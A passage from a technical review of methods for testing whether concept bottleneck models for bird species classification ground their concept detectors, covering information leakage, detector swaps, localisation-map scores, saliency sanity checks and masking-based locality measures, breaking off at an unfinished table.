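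The terms for the true labels come from counting how often each combination occurs. The other terms must be estimated, because a continuous score rarely takes the same value twice. Researchers can sort the scores into bins and count again, or train a classifier to predict the class from the score. With a classifier, the entropy of the class minus the average log loss on new images gives a lower bound on the information, up to sampling error. Estimation is harder for a CEM, which represents each concept as a vector. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) provides synthetic data for checking such estimates. The labels in this data depend on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term, and the researchers control how much of the input goes into each.

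Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's vectors can carry class information beyond what is in its scalar concept activations. The embedding gaps that Saralajew's team measured are consistent with this, and are easier to interpret because they are in units of accuracy rather than bits.

Averaging over concepts can hide a large leak. If each of 112 scores leaked only 0.05 bits of class information, the average would look negligible. But if the leaks did not overlap, the total could be as much as 5.6 bits, out of the roughly 7.6 needed to identify one of 200 equally common species. A probe on all the scores could detect the combined leak.

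Concept-task leakage also fails to detect the species lookup table. A detector that recognises the species and outputs its class-level label has zero leakage, because its output carries exactly as much information about the class as the label does.

### Swapping detectors between models

If a model's detectors encode the class in a private code, its own class predictor can read the code but another model's probably can't. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for this by training several CBMs independently and exchanging their detectors. Let $A_{b \to a}$ be the task accuracy when the detectors of model $b$ feed the class predictor of model $a$. The swap drop is

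$$\Delta_{b \to a} = A_{a \to a} - A_{b \to a},$$

and the ratio $A_{b \to a}/A_{a \to a}$ is the relative retention.

The researchers first tried this on generated images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. They trained five CBMs jointly at each of three values of $\lambda$, the weight on the concept labels:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy with own detectors | Accuracy with swapped detectors | Concept accuracy |
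|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With little weight on the concept labels, each model classified almost perfectly using its own code, and swapping reduced accuracy to about chance. Results varied widely between pairs, probably because some codes happened to match. Training one set of detectors together with five class predictors, and hiding random concepts from each predictor, raised accuracy after swapping to 48.6% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Concept accuracy rose only to 62.3%, so most of the problem remained.

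On CUB with $\lambda = 1$, five jointly trained models averaged 70.7% accuracy with their own detectors and 70.2% with swapped ones. The average is more reliable than any single pair because a swap also changes the quality of the detectors. For example, giving the weakest model another model's detectors raised its accuracy by more than three points.

The researchers also checked whether the class predictors only counted how many concepts were present. They fed in the true labels but shuffled which concept each value belonged to, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The class predictors therefore depended on which concepts were present.

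The CUB result rules out a large private code in these models, but not in the joint models of Koh and colleagues, who used $\lambda = 0.01$. It also doesn't rule out a shared proxy, because five networks trained on the same class-level labels could all have learned to rely on the species. Their detectors would then be interchangeable without being grounded. The paper gives a similar example, in which wings always appear against a blue background and a detector trained with concept labels learns the background instead.

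### When the concept list is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing all leakage would be a mistake, because most concept lists leave out something the task needs. If "scales" isn't on the list, for example, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles from its concepts alone. Its accuracy will then be lower unless it gets the missing information from somewhere else in the image.

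The paper calls leakage benign if it adds this information without interfering with the concepts. To define this, it splits each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Let $X$ be the image, let $C$ and $R$ stand for all the labels and all the residuals, and let the subscript $-i$ mean every concept except $i$. The two conditions are:

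- Sufficiency: $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. The residuals contain everything the image reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts.
- Localisation: $I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The part that a correction changes contributes as much information about the class as the true concept would.

"Localisation" here refers to a place in the model's representation, not a region of the image. The paper encourages benign leakage by adding a term to the training objective that measures the class error after replacing every concept with its true value. This term favours a class predictor that uses the concepts correctly and takes only the missing information from the residuals.

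The main experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM reached a task accuracy of 47.6%, while a hybrid CBM with the extra training term and 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concepts reached 73.3%. Their concept AUC-ROCs were almost the same, at 93.9% and 93.7%, and the hybrid benefited more from corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, nearly as many as two independently trained CBMs (4.5). When the hybrid was trained without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.0.

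These results show that leakage does not always make corrections fail. Similarly, Havasi and colleagues had already found that corrections worked about as well when the model had a side channel, a set of extra hard concepts learned without labels, as when it did not. But *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to correct the model.

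Part of this dispute is about what an explanation should cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, so a partial explanation from a more accurate model is preferable. But a hard CBM's concept predictions fully determine its class prediction, even if that prediction is often wrong. Someone auditing a decision may therefore prefer a hard CBM to a hybrid that is more accurate because it also uses information outside the concepts.

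Researchers can at least report how much information about the class a model's concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score, $I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X)$, the share of the available class information that the concepts contain. A score of 1 means the image adds no information about the class beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which compares how well soft and hard concept scores predict the class. If soft scores do much better, the concept list may not suit the task.

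Saralajew and colleagues argue that before calling leakage benign, one must find out where the extra information comes from and whether the scores are still grounded. The two conditions above don't settle whether the scores are grounded, because they concern how information is arranged inside the model. A "yellow crown" detector that relied on the bird's species could satisfy both.

### Corrections replace the detector's output

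A successful correction doesn't show that a detector is grounded, because the correction overwrites the detector's score. In the swap experiment, class predictors given only the true class-level labels predicted the right species 99.5% of the time. If someone corrected all 112 concepts, these models would be just as accurate even if the detectors produced random numbers.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* trained an ordinary network on CUB with no penalty for wrong concept predictions. During training, it overwrote 22 of the network's internal units with true concept values and penalised errors in the resulting class prediction. Correcting more of these units made the finished network more accurate, as it would in a good CBM. Without correction, the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC-ROC of 80.8%, well below the roughly 94% of the trained detectors.

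Correcting only some concepts is a little more informative, because the class predictor must combine the new values with the remaining scores. If accuracy falls, the remaining scores may conflict with the true values, or the correction may have erased information that the class predictor used. If accuracy rises, the corrected values were useful, but the detectors could still be relying on the wrong evidence. Finding out what a detector responds to requires tracing its score back to the image or changing the image.

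## Checking where in the image the evidence lies

Tracing a concept score back to the image starts with a localisation map, which shows how much each region contributed to the score. If a "yellow belly" detector is grounded, its map should be strongest on the belly. The test has five steps:

1. Select test images that show the concept and in which the relevant part is visible.
2. Compute a localisation map for that concept's score. A map for the class score won't do, because it mixes many concepts.
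3. Find the true region. CUB has a point for each body part, and other datasets have boxes or masks (pixel-by-pixel outlines).
4. Score how well the map matches the region.
5. Compute the same score for a baseline, such as a map that always peaks at the centre of the image.

### The first maps

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made maps like these for CBMs and judged them by eye. They used three methods based on gradients, which measure how much a score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The simplest uses the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

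The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". Independently trained models had the same fault as jointly trained ones, so joint training can't be the only cause. But a handful of pictures can't show how common the fault is, and the researchers suspected that such methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Later work replaced the visual judgement with scores, but this didn't resolve the doubt about the maps.

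### Four scores for a map

The concept trustworthiness score of Huang and colleagues draws a box 90 pixels wide around the map's highest point and counts a hit if the box contains the annotated part. With $C$ concepts, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbf{1}\left[r^*_c(x) \subseteq r_c(x)\right],$$

where $I_c$ is the set of images with concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ is the box and $r^*_c(x)$ is the annotated location.

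Saralajew and colleagues use the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which measures the distance from the map's peak $\hat{p}$ to the annotated point $p$:

$$\text{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert}{L} < \alpha\right].$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.15. They describe $L$ as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula uses the image width of 224 pixels, so the permitted distance is about 34 pixels.

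The segmentation score in *Probing the Probes* uses the whole map. For a linear probe with weights $v$ and bias $b$, applied to a grid of activations $z$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the contribution of one grid cell is

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_k v_{k,h,w}\, z_{k,h,w},$$

where $k$ runs over the channels (the numbers that describe each cell). These contributions add up to exactly the probe's output. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's mask $m$, averaged over images:

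$$\frac{\sum_{h,w} m_{h,w}\,\phi^+_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w}\phi^+_{h,w}}, \qquad \phi^+ = \max(\phi, 0).$$

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a concept location metric for post-hoc CBMs. Their map weights each channel of the activation grid by the matching entry of the CAV. They take the $l$ concepts that contributed most to the class prediction, keep the strongest part of each map as a region $\Omega_j$, and compute the share of regions that contain the annotated point $p_j$:

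$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}\left[p_j \in \Omega_j\right].$$

The size of the region is a setting, and they tried a twelfth, a quarter and half of the image.

#### A worked example

Suppose a "yellow belly" detector produces this map on a 4-by-4 grid. The belly covers the two cells in bold, and its annotated point is in the middle of the right-hand one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
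|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Row 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Row 3 | −0.3 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Row 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The positive values add up to 4.0 and the belly cells to 1.2, so the segmentation score is 1.2/4.0 = 0.30. The peak is in the top row, where the head is. If the image is 224 pixels wide, the peak is about 125 pixels from the belly's point, so it is a miss under both peak-based scores. The last column below gives the expected result for a map unrelated to the concept.

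| Score | Result for this map | Unrelated map |
|---|---|---|
| Concept trustworthiness | Miss | Up to 16% |
| PCK at 0.15 | Miss | Up to 7% |
| Segmentation score | 0.30 | 0.125, the belly's share of the grid |
| Location metric, a twelfth of the image | Miss | 8% |
| Location metric, a quarter of the image | Hit | 25% |

The same map can therefore pass on one score and fail on another. The peak-based scores leave out the belly's contribution because the head's is larger. The location metric counts a hit once the region is large enough, even though the head contributed more.

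The segmentation score also depends on the bias, which has no effect on how a detector ranks images. Raising the bias by 4.8 adds 0.3 to every cell. The positive values then add up to 7.8 and the belly cells to 1.8, so the score falls to 0.23. Anyone comparing two probes should check that a difference in their biases doesn't account for the result.

### Results for concept bottleneck models

Huang and colleagues scored five kinds of CBM on eight backbones, the pretrained networks that supply the image features. Five were convolutional networks and three were vision transformers. The researchers cropped each photograph to the bird and kept only the concepts that relate to a body part. The ranges below are trustworthiness scores across backbones:

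| Model | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Their model, basic version | 43.2–47.2% | 30.2–34.7% |
| Their model, full version | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

A label-free CBM gets its concept labels from a vision-language model. Task accuracy did not reflect these differences. With the smallest convolutional network, the standard CBM classified 77.2% of birds correctly and the full version of the new model 78.6%, but their trustworthiness scores were 22.6% and 62.8%.

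If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, a randomly placed box would contain a point near the middle of the image 16% of the time. Standard CBMs built on transformers did no better than that, and those built on convolutional networks did only slightly better.

The comparison with the new model is less direct, because the maps came from different methods. For the older CBMs, the researchers used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that worked best of the methods they tried. Their own model compares each region of the image with 2,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, and computes every concept score from these comparisons. Its map for a concept averages only the ten prototypes with the largest weights, so it leaves out the contributions of the other 1,990.

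The full version also trains these maps directly. One term in its training objective makes the maps of concepts that share a body part more similar and the maps of other concepts less similar, which raised the score on one backbone from 52.4% to 64.1%. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect changes in the maps more than changes in the evidence behind the scores. However, removing the relevant regions also reduced the full version's concept accuracy more than the basic version's.

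Aysel and colleagues found even weaker localisation in post-hoc CBMs. The region highlighted for the concept that contributed most to each prediction contained the right body part 13.3% of the time when it covered a twelfth of the image, 33.4% when it covered a quarter and 59.0% when it covered half. A random region would contain the right part about 8%, 25% and 50% of the time. Many maps covered the whole bird, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

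Some of these failures occur because the metric includes concepts that the model ranks highly but the bird doesn't have, rather than because of bad localisation. For one American redstart, the most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. Over the whole test set, the top concept matched the labels in only 49.3% of images. Scoring present and absent concepts separately would show how often a detector uses the wrong region for a concept that is present.

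#### Training with boxes

Giving a model information about locations during training doesn't guarantee that it will use the right ones. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, compared label-free CBMs using Grad-CAM maps and hand-drawn boxes. Their scores were inclusion (how often the highlighted area contains the part's annotated point), intersection over union (the overlap between area and box, divided by the total region they cover) and the share of the box that the area covers. The results on CUB were:

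| Model | Inclusion | Intersection over union | Share of box covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Their model | 72.4% | 29.7% | 51.2% |

VLG-CBM learns its concepts with the help of boxes from an object detector, yet it localised them worse than the ordinary label-free CBM.

The new model had the highest scores, but its training objective includes a map almost identical to the Grad-CAM map used in the evaluation, and pushes that map towards the regions that match each concept. Its gain in intersection over union was also small. A larger highlighted area is more likely to include a point and cover a box, and an area that filled the whole image would score 100% on both measures. Intersection over union penalises the excess area, so it should be reported with those two measures.

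### How the head becomes a proxy

The clearest evidence about location comes from the model with 33-pixel patches that Saralajew and colleagues trained. Each of its concept scores comes from the single best-matching patch, so the researchers know exactly where the score came from, without Grad-CAM or any other approximation. The team trained one version on class-level labels and another on instance-level labels, and measured how often the winning patch was within 34 pixels of the right part:

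| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All concepts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

When trained on class-level labels, the detectors for body, wing and tail concepts mostly responded to the head. These labels stay the same even when the belly is hidden, so a detector that recognises the species by its face can match them better than one that responds to yellow bellies. Training doesn't discourage this, because the model never receives the part locations.

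Instance-level labels weaken the shortcut, because the face detector is wrong on images where the belly is hidden and the worker left its colour unmarked. With these labels, the ratio between the head and body results fell from 4.4 to 1.3.

The 0.80 for head concepts is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. If nearly every detector responds to the head, the detectors for head concepts will respond in the right place even if they respond to the wrong feature. The parts of the head are also close together, so a patch near the eye can count as correct for the forehead, crown or throat.

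A stricter test takes pairs of concepts with the same description on different parts, such as "yellow crown" and "yellow belly". It measures how often a detector's winning patch is closer to the part named in its concept than to the part named in the other. Chance is 0.5. A model whose detectors all responded to the head would also score about 0.5 on pairs like this one, since "yellow crown" would always succeed and "yellow belly" would always fail. The detectors scored 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with instance-level labels, so even with instance-level labels they often failed to separate similar concepts on different parts.

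Some misses may be counted wrongly, because CUB marks even a part as large as a wing with a single point, and a patch can show the wing and still be more than 34 pixels from that point. This can't explain the difference between the two columns, because both versions were scored against the same points. The test also covers only correct positive predictions, on images where the worker was fairly certain and the part was visible, so it doesn't show which region led a detector to predict a yellow belly on a bird without one.

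### Results for probes

*Probing the Probes* applied the segmentation score to probes for everyday objects in a pretrained ResNet50. The researchers trained some probes as ordinary classifiers and others to reproduce the object's mask, so that a grid cell should contribute positively only where the object is. They also averaged the two kinds. Each kind had a second version that used the same weights at every grid position.

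| Probe | Accuracy | Segmentation score | Accuracy, same weights everywhere | Segmentation score, same weights everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 0.161 | 84.8% | 0.186 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 0.231 | 72.8% | 0.225 |
| Average of the two | 83.1% | 0.193 | 84.8% | 0.205 |

For every probe, more than three-quarters of the positive contributions were outside the object. Mask training improved the segmentation score but greatly reduced accuracy. Averaging the mask-trained direction with the ordinary classifier's direction kept the classifier's accuracy and part of the improvement in localisation, so better localisation doesn't always reduce accuracy.

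The absolute values are hard to judge without knowing the objects' average size. If the objects covered 16% of the image on average, an evenly spread map would match the ordinary classifier's score of 0.16. The differences between probes are more informative because all the probes were tested on the same objects.

The maps also revealed a proxy that the researchers would not have identified from the score alone. Probes for "building" often gave a large weight to the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that the corners help show whether a photograph was taken outdoors, perhaps because they contain sky. Probes that used the same weights everywhere in the image relied on the corners much less often.

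### When the map misdescribes the model

A map that highlights the wrong region can mean that the detector is ungrounded or that the map is wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that some popular methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. The paper compares such maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. An outline of a bird can look like a plausible explanation even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

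One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. A second test trains another model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original model's. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM are among the methods that fail.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of tasks confounded these experiments, so some of the failures may reflect the tasks more than the methods. For example, if one object dominates every picture, two very different models might both depend on it, and a good method would give them similar maps. Failing these tests is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless.

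The same idea gives a control for concept detectors, which is to retrain the detector on shuffled concept labels and recompute its localisation score. If the score hardly changes, it mostly reflects where birds and their parts tend to be in the pictures.

#### Highlighting a region the model can't use

Passing the sanity checks doesn't make a method accurate. Ordinary Grad-CAM passes them, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that it can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the output. They trained an image classifier with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not influence the prediction. The right class was still among the model's top five predictions for 87.0% of images, but Grad-CAM highlighted areas in the unused part.

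Grad-CAM can highlight parts of the image that don't affect the model's output, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 at the top of the image and 3 at the bottom, and the next layer multiplies the top by 1 and the bottom by 0. The output is 2, all of it from the top. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 1 and 0, to get a weight of 0.5, so its map is 1.0 at the top and 1.5 at the bottom, even though the bottom contributes nothing to the output. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Most other variants, including Grad-CAM++, have the same fault as Grad-CAM.

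This fault shouldn't affect ordinary Grad-CAM maps of a standard CBM, which averages its grid of features and applies a linear layer, so each channel does have the same weight at every position. The fault can affect detectors with further layers that treat positions differently. Anyone using Grad-CAM should therefore check which layers follow the grid, or use HiResCAM instead.

#### Features that don't line up with the image

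Even a map that correctly divides a score among the cells of the grid may not show where the evidence was in the photograph. In a deep network, the vector at one position can depend on most or all of the image. The cell covering the bird's head might contain information about its belly, and the map would then highlight the head for a detector that depends on the belly. The map could also highlight the belly for a belly detector that depends on the head, which would make an ungrounded detector look grounded. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that each vector describes the part of the image at its position, and they added two training terms to encourage this.

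The problem is at least as serious for vision transformers, in which every patch exchanges information with all the others. This may partly explain their low scores in the benchmark.

Naming an attention map after a body part doesn't ensure that the map points to that part. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a CBM with a separate attention map for each of 12 body parts. A wing-colour detector receives only the vector from the "wing" map. Without training to align them with annotated keypoints, the maps pointed to the right part about as often as expected by chance. Aligning them on about 27 annotated images gave roughly three-quarters of the pointing accuracy reached with the full set of keypoints. Species accuracy stayed within a point of a fully supervised baseline throughout, so it didn't reveal when the "wing" map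 was off the wing. Even when a map is on the right part, the transformer vectors it selects can contain information from other parts of the bird.

Models with small receptive fields avoid the problem because the score can't depend on anything outside a known patch. A miss in the 33-pixel model is therefore much stronger evidence than a miss on a Grad-CAM map. But this test applies only to models built this way. It doesn't show whether a standard CBM trained on the same labels also uses the head, though the head would help it predict those labels too.

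### Concepts with no location

Size, overall shape and main colour don't belong to one body part, so Saralajew and colleagues exclude all three from their localisation test. Aysel and colleagues keep 89 of the 112 CUB concepts for the same reason. Researchers reporting a localisation result should state how many concepts they left out, because a good score on "beak" and "wing" concepts is no evidence about "medium-sized".

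For whole-bird concepts, the bird's outline can serve as the true region. This check would expose a shape detector that depends on the background, but it couldn't distinguish one that uses the bird's shape from one that recognises its face. Size is harder to check because a person may need a nearby leaf or branch to judge how big a bird is, so evidence outside the outline can be legitimate. Ramachandram handles size and shape with a separate attention map that can cover the whole bird and has no preferred location.

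Some concepts belong to several parts, so the researcher has to decide which parts count as correct. For example, Saralajew's team match "head pattern" to the crown, forehead and nape, and "upperparts" to the back and crown. Researchers should make these choices before anyone sees the maps, since listing more parts makes a hit more likely.

### The right place and the wrong property

Like locality, a localisation score can't show whether a detector uses the right property of a part. All 15 belly colours in CUB have the same true region, so a "yellow belly" detector that responded to any belly could get a perfect score. Measuring its accuracy on birds with other belly colours would expose this problem. It wouldn't expose a detector that recognises a bird's species from the pattern of its belly feathers, because with class-level labels that detector could be both accurate and well localised.

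*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise notes that accurate segmentation is not enough to make a CBM reliable. A localisation test is most informative when a model with exact maps fails it, because the detector must then have used something other than the named part. If the model passes, the detector may be using the right property or another one in the same place. Separating a belly's colour from its pattern, for example, requires images in which the colour changes while the pattern stays the same.

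## Hiding or perturbing parts of the image

Changing the photograph and measuring how the concept score changes is a more direct test than a localisation map, which only estimates where the score came from. If a "yellow belly" detector is grounded, its score should fall when a mask hides the belly and stay about the same when a mask hides the tail. Both masks are needed because a detector that reacts to any damage would pass the belly test, and one whose score never changes would pass the tail test.

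A basic version of the test has four steps:

1. Choose test images that show the concept, with the relevant part visible and the concept correctly predicted.
2. Hide the part with a target mask and record how far the concept score drops.
3. Repeat this with a random mask of the same size, and then with an unrelated mask over a different part.
4. Subtract each control drop from the target drop, and average the results for each concept.

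The unrelated mask is a stricter control than the random mask, which often lands on the background. Keeping the sign of each change is also important, because an average of absolute changes would count a rise in a concept score as a correct response. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) gives an example in which hiding the relevant parts of a bird raised several of the affected concept scores.

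The mask's fill can also leave evidence of a concept behind or add some. A black fill can look like a black belly, and a fill with the average colour of the training images can look like a grey or brown one. A blur removes feather patterns but leaves a yellow belly yellow, so it is a weak test of colour concepts. Running the test with two fills, and reporting colours separately from shapes and patterns, would show how much the fill affects the result.

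### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues defined three measures based on this idea, one for each way of changing the image. Let $g(x)_j$ be the score for concept $j$ in image $x$, and let $L_j(x)$ be the region that determines the concept. Each measure averages over the $k$ concepts, and the formulas below are for a single image.

Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause by altering pixels outside the region:

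$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,=\,x \text{ on } L_j(x)} \left|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\right|.$$

The researchers search for the worst $x'$ by gradient descent. Despite its name, this measure is unrelated to class information in the scores.

Locality intervention uses only real images. It compares the score with the scores of all other images that have the same label $c_j$ for the concept, and takes the largest difference:

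$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,:\,c_j(x')\,=\,c_j(x)} \left|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\right|.$$

Locality masking has two parts. Let $M(x,j)$ be the image with the region of concept $j$ hidden, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with it. Then

$$\text{relevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j\right|, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j}\left|g(M(x,i))_j - g(x)_j\right|.$$

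A detector that respects locality should have high relevant masking and low irrelevant masking.

### Results on generated shapes

Raman's team first used generated images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were "is a square" and "is a triangle" for each position. The shapes were independent of each other, so information from the wrong position could not improve a detector's predictions.

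The researchers trained networks with three to seven layers. All reached perfect concept and task accuracy, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in every seven-layer model. Seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0 when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant, so they attribute the increase to depth. In fully connected networks, greater depth did not consistently raise leakage. Adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training set, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Strong weight decay lowered it to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy.

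Locality leakage measures how much an adversary could change a detector's score by altering the image outside the concept's region, which may differ greatly from how much the detector relies on that part of ordinary images. Suppose a detector's score is $\sigma(8a + 0.1b - 4)$, where $\sigma$ converts a number to a probability, $a$ is evidence inside the region and $b$ is something outside it. On ordinary images, both lie between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$, changing $b$ from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0.982 to 0.984. But the definition of leakage puts no limit on pixel values, and setting $b$ to −100 moves the score to 0.002. The leakage is therefore 0.98, although $b$ hardly affects the score on ordinary images.

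The researchers partly answer this objection with a version of the search that penalises large changes, which still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1. That is a real weakness if someone might tamper with the images. It still doesn't show that the detector relies on the wrong position in an untampered image, and the masking results suggest that the seven-layer network doesn't:

| Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
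|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. The CBM has the worst leakage but separates relevant from irrelevant masks far better than the other two.

The plain CBM's relevant masking of 0.500 is what a grounded detector should produce. Suppose a concept has base rate $b$, and the detector gives the correct score of 0 or 1 when the part is visible and $b$ when it is hidden. Hiding the part then changes the score by $1-b$ in a share $b$ of images and by $b$ in the rest, an average of $2b(1-b)$. If squares and triangles are equally common, this is 0.5. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly for their lower leakage, but the masking results on these images favour the plain CBM.

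#### Varying the combinations of concepts

The researchers trained models on 25% to 100% of the available concept combinations and found that the intervention measure fell as models saw more of them. At 50%, it had fallen to 0.06 on the images with eight shapes and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They conclude that varied training data help a model tell concepts apart, which fits their theorem about predicting one concept from others.

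However, removing combinations also removes training images. If the CUB labels were class-level, as is usual, leaving out half the combinations also leaves out about half the species. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more data.

The measure also penalises harmless differences in confidence. A grounded "yellow crown" detector might give 0.95 to a crown in full sun and 0.60 to one in shade. Both predictions are correct, but the measure records a difference of 0.35. Because it takes the maximum, a single badly misjudged photograph can raise the result for every other image with the same label. But a detector that recognised the species perfectly and output its class-level label would get 0, the best possible value. The formula never refers to a region of the image, so it measures how consistent the scores are among images with the same label rather than locality.

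#### Why the purity scores missed the difference

Raman's team also computed the two purity scores, OIS and NIS, for networks of different depths trained on images with two shapes. OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, so every model appeared pure by both scores, even though locality leakage varied widely.

OIS and NIS are both computed on unaltered images. Two detectors that give the same scores on every test image must therefore have the same OIS and NIS, apart from noise in the helper networks, even if they would respond differently to altered images. Here the detectors were perfectly accurate and the shapes were independent, so a score for the left-hand shape contained almost no information about the right-hand one.

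The purity scores can still be correct. The seven-layer CBM may have behaved well on ordinary images, as its masking result suggests, and only altered images could reveal its sensitivity. Conversely, locality tests can't detect a score that encodes extra information using only pixels from the right region.

### Hiding parts of real photographs

For CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels within 30% of the image width of a part's centre, leaving out any that were closer to another part. For COCO, they used ten kinds of object and blacked out each object's box. The results were:

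| Dataset | Model | Task accuracy | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 67.1% | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 74.6% | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 68.1% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 68.2% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 83.9% | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 83.6% | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In every model tested on CUB, hiding the part named in a concept had almost the same effect as hiding another part. Filling the masks with the average colour gave similar results. For example, hiding the belly changed the scores for back concepts by 0.10.

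Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at either figure alone, because the average includes absent concepts, whose scores are already near 0 and cannot fall much. By the formula above, a grounded detector for a concept with a base rate of 10% would have a relevant masking of only 0.18. The CBM's relevant masking of 0.113 is therefore not alarming by itself, but its irrelevant masking of 0.107 is alarming because it is almost as high.

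These are changes in score, although the paper sometimes describes them as losses of accuracy. A score can fall from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the prediction. Small values also make comparisons between models less reliable. On COCO, the paper reports a wider gap for ProbCBM than for the CBM, which is true of the ratio (3.0 against 1.5) but not of the difference (0.016 against 0.049).

To examine tail colour and tail shape more closely, the team selected predictions with at least 75% confidence and widened the mask from 1% to 30% of the image width. Even the largest masks barely changed these predictions. The team suggests that the detectors infer the tail from other parts, such as the chest, perhaps because the tail is not visible in some training photographs.

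A detector may use a part even if the target mask barely changes its score. Suppose either a yellow belly or the face of a yellow-bellied species is enough to make the detector respond. Hiding only one of them would barely change the score. Adding a mask that hides both the belly and the face, and another that hides everything except the belly, would distinguish this detector from one that ignores the belly.

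### Part occlusion in the CUB audit

Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts instead of blacking them out, and compared the target mask with both controls. They tested a CEM and their local model, which computes each concept score from a single 33-pixel patch. Both models had learned from class-level labels.

| Model | Drop under target mask | Target minus random | Target minus unrelated | Class predictions that changed |
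|---|---|---|---|---|
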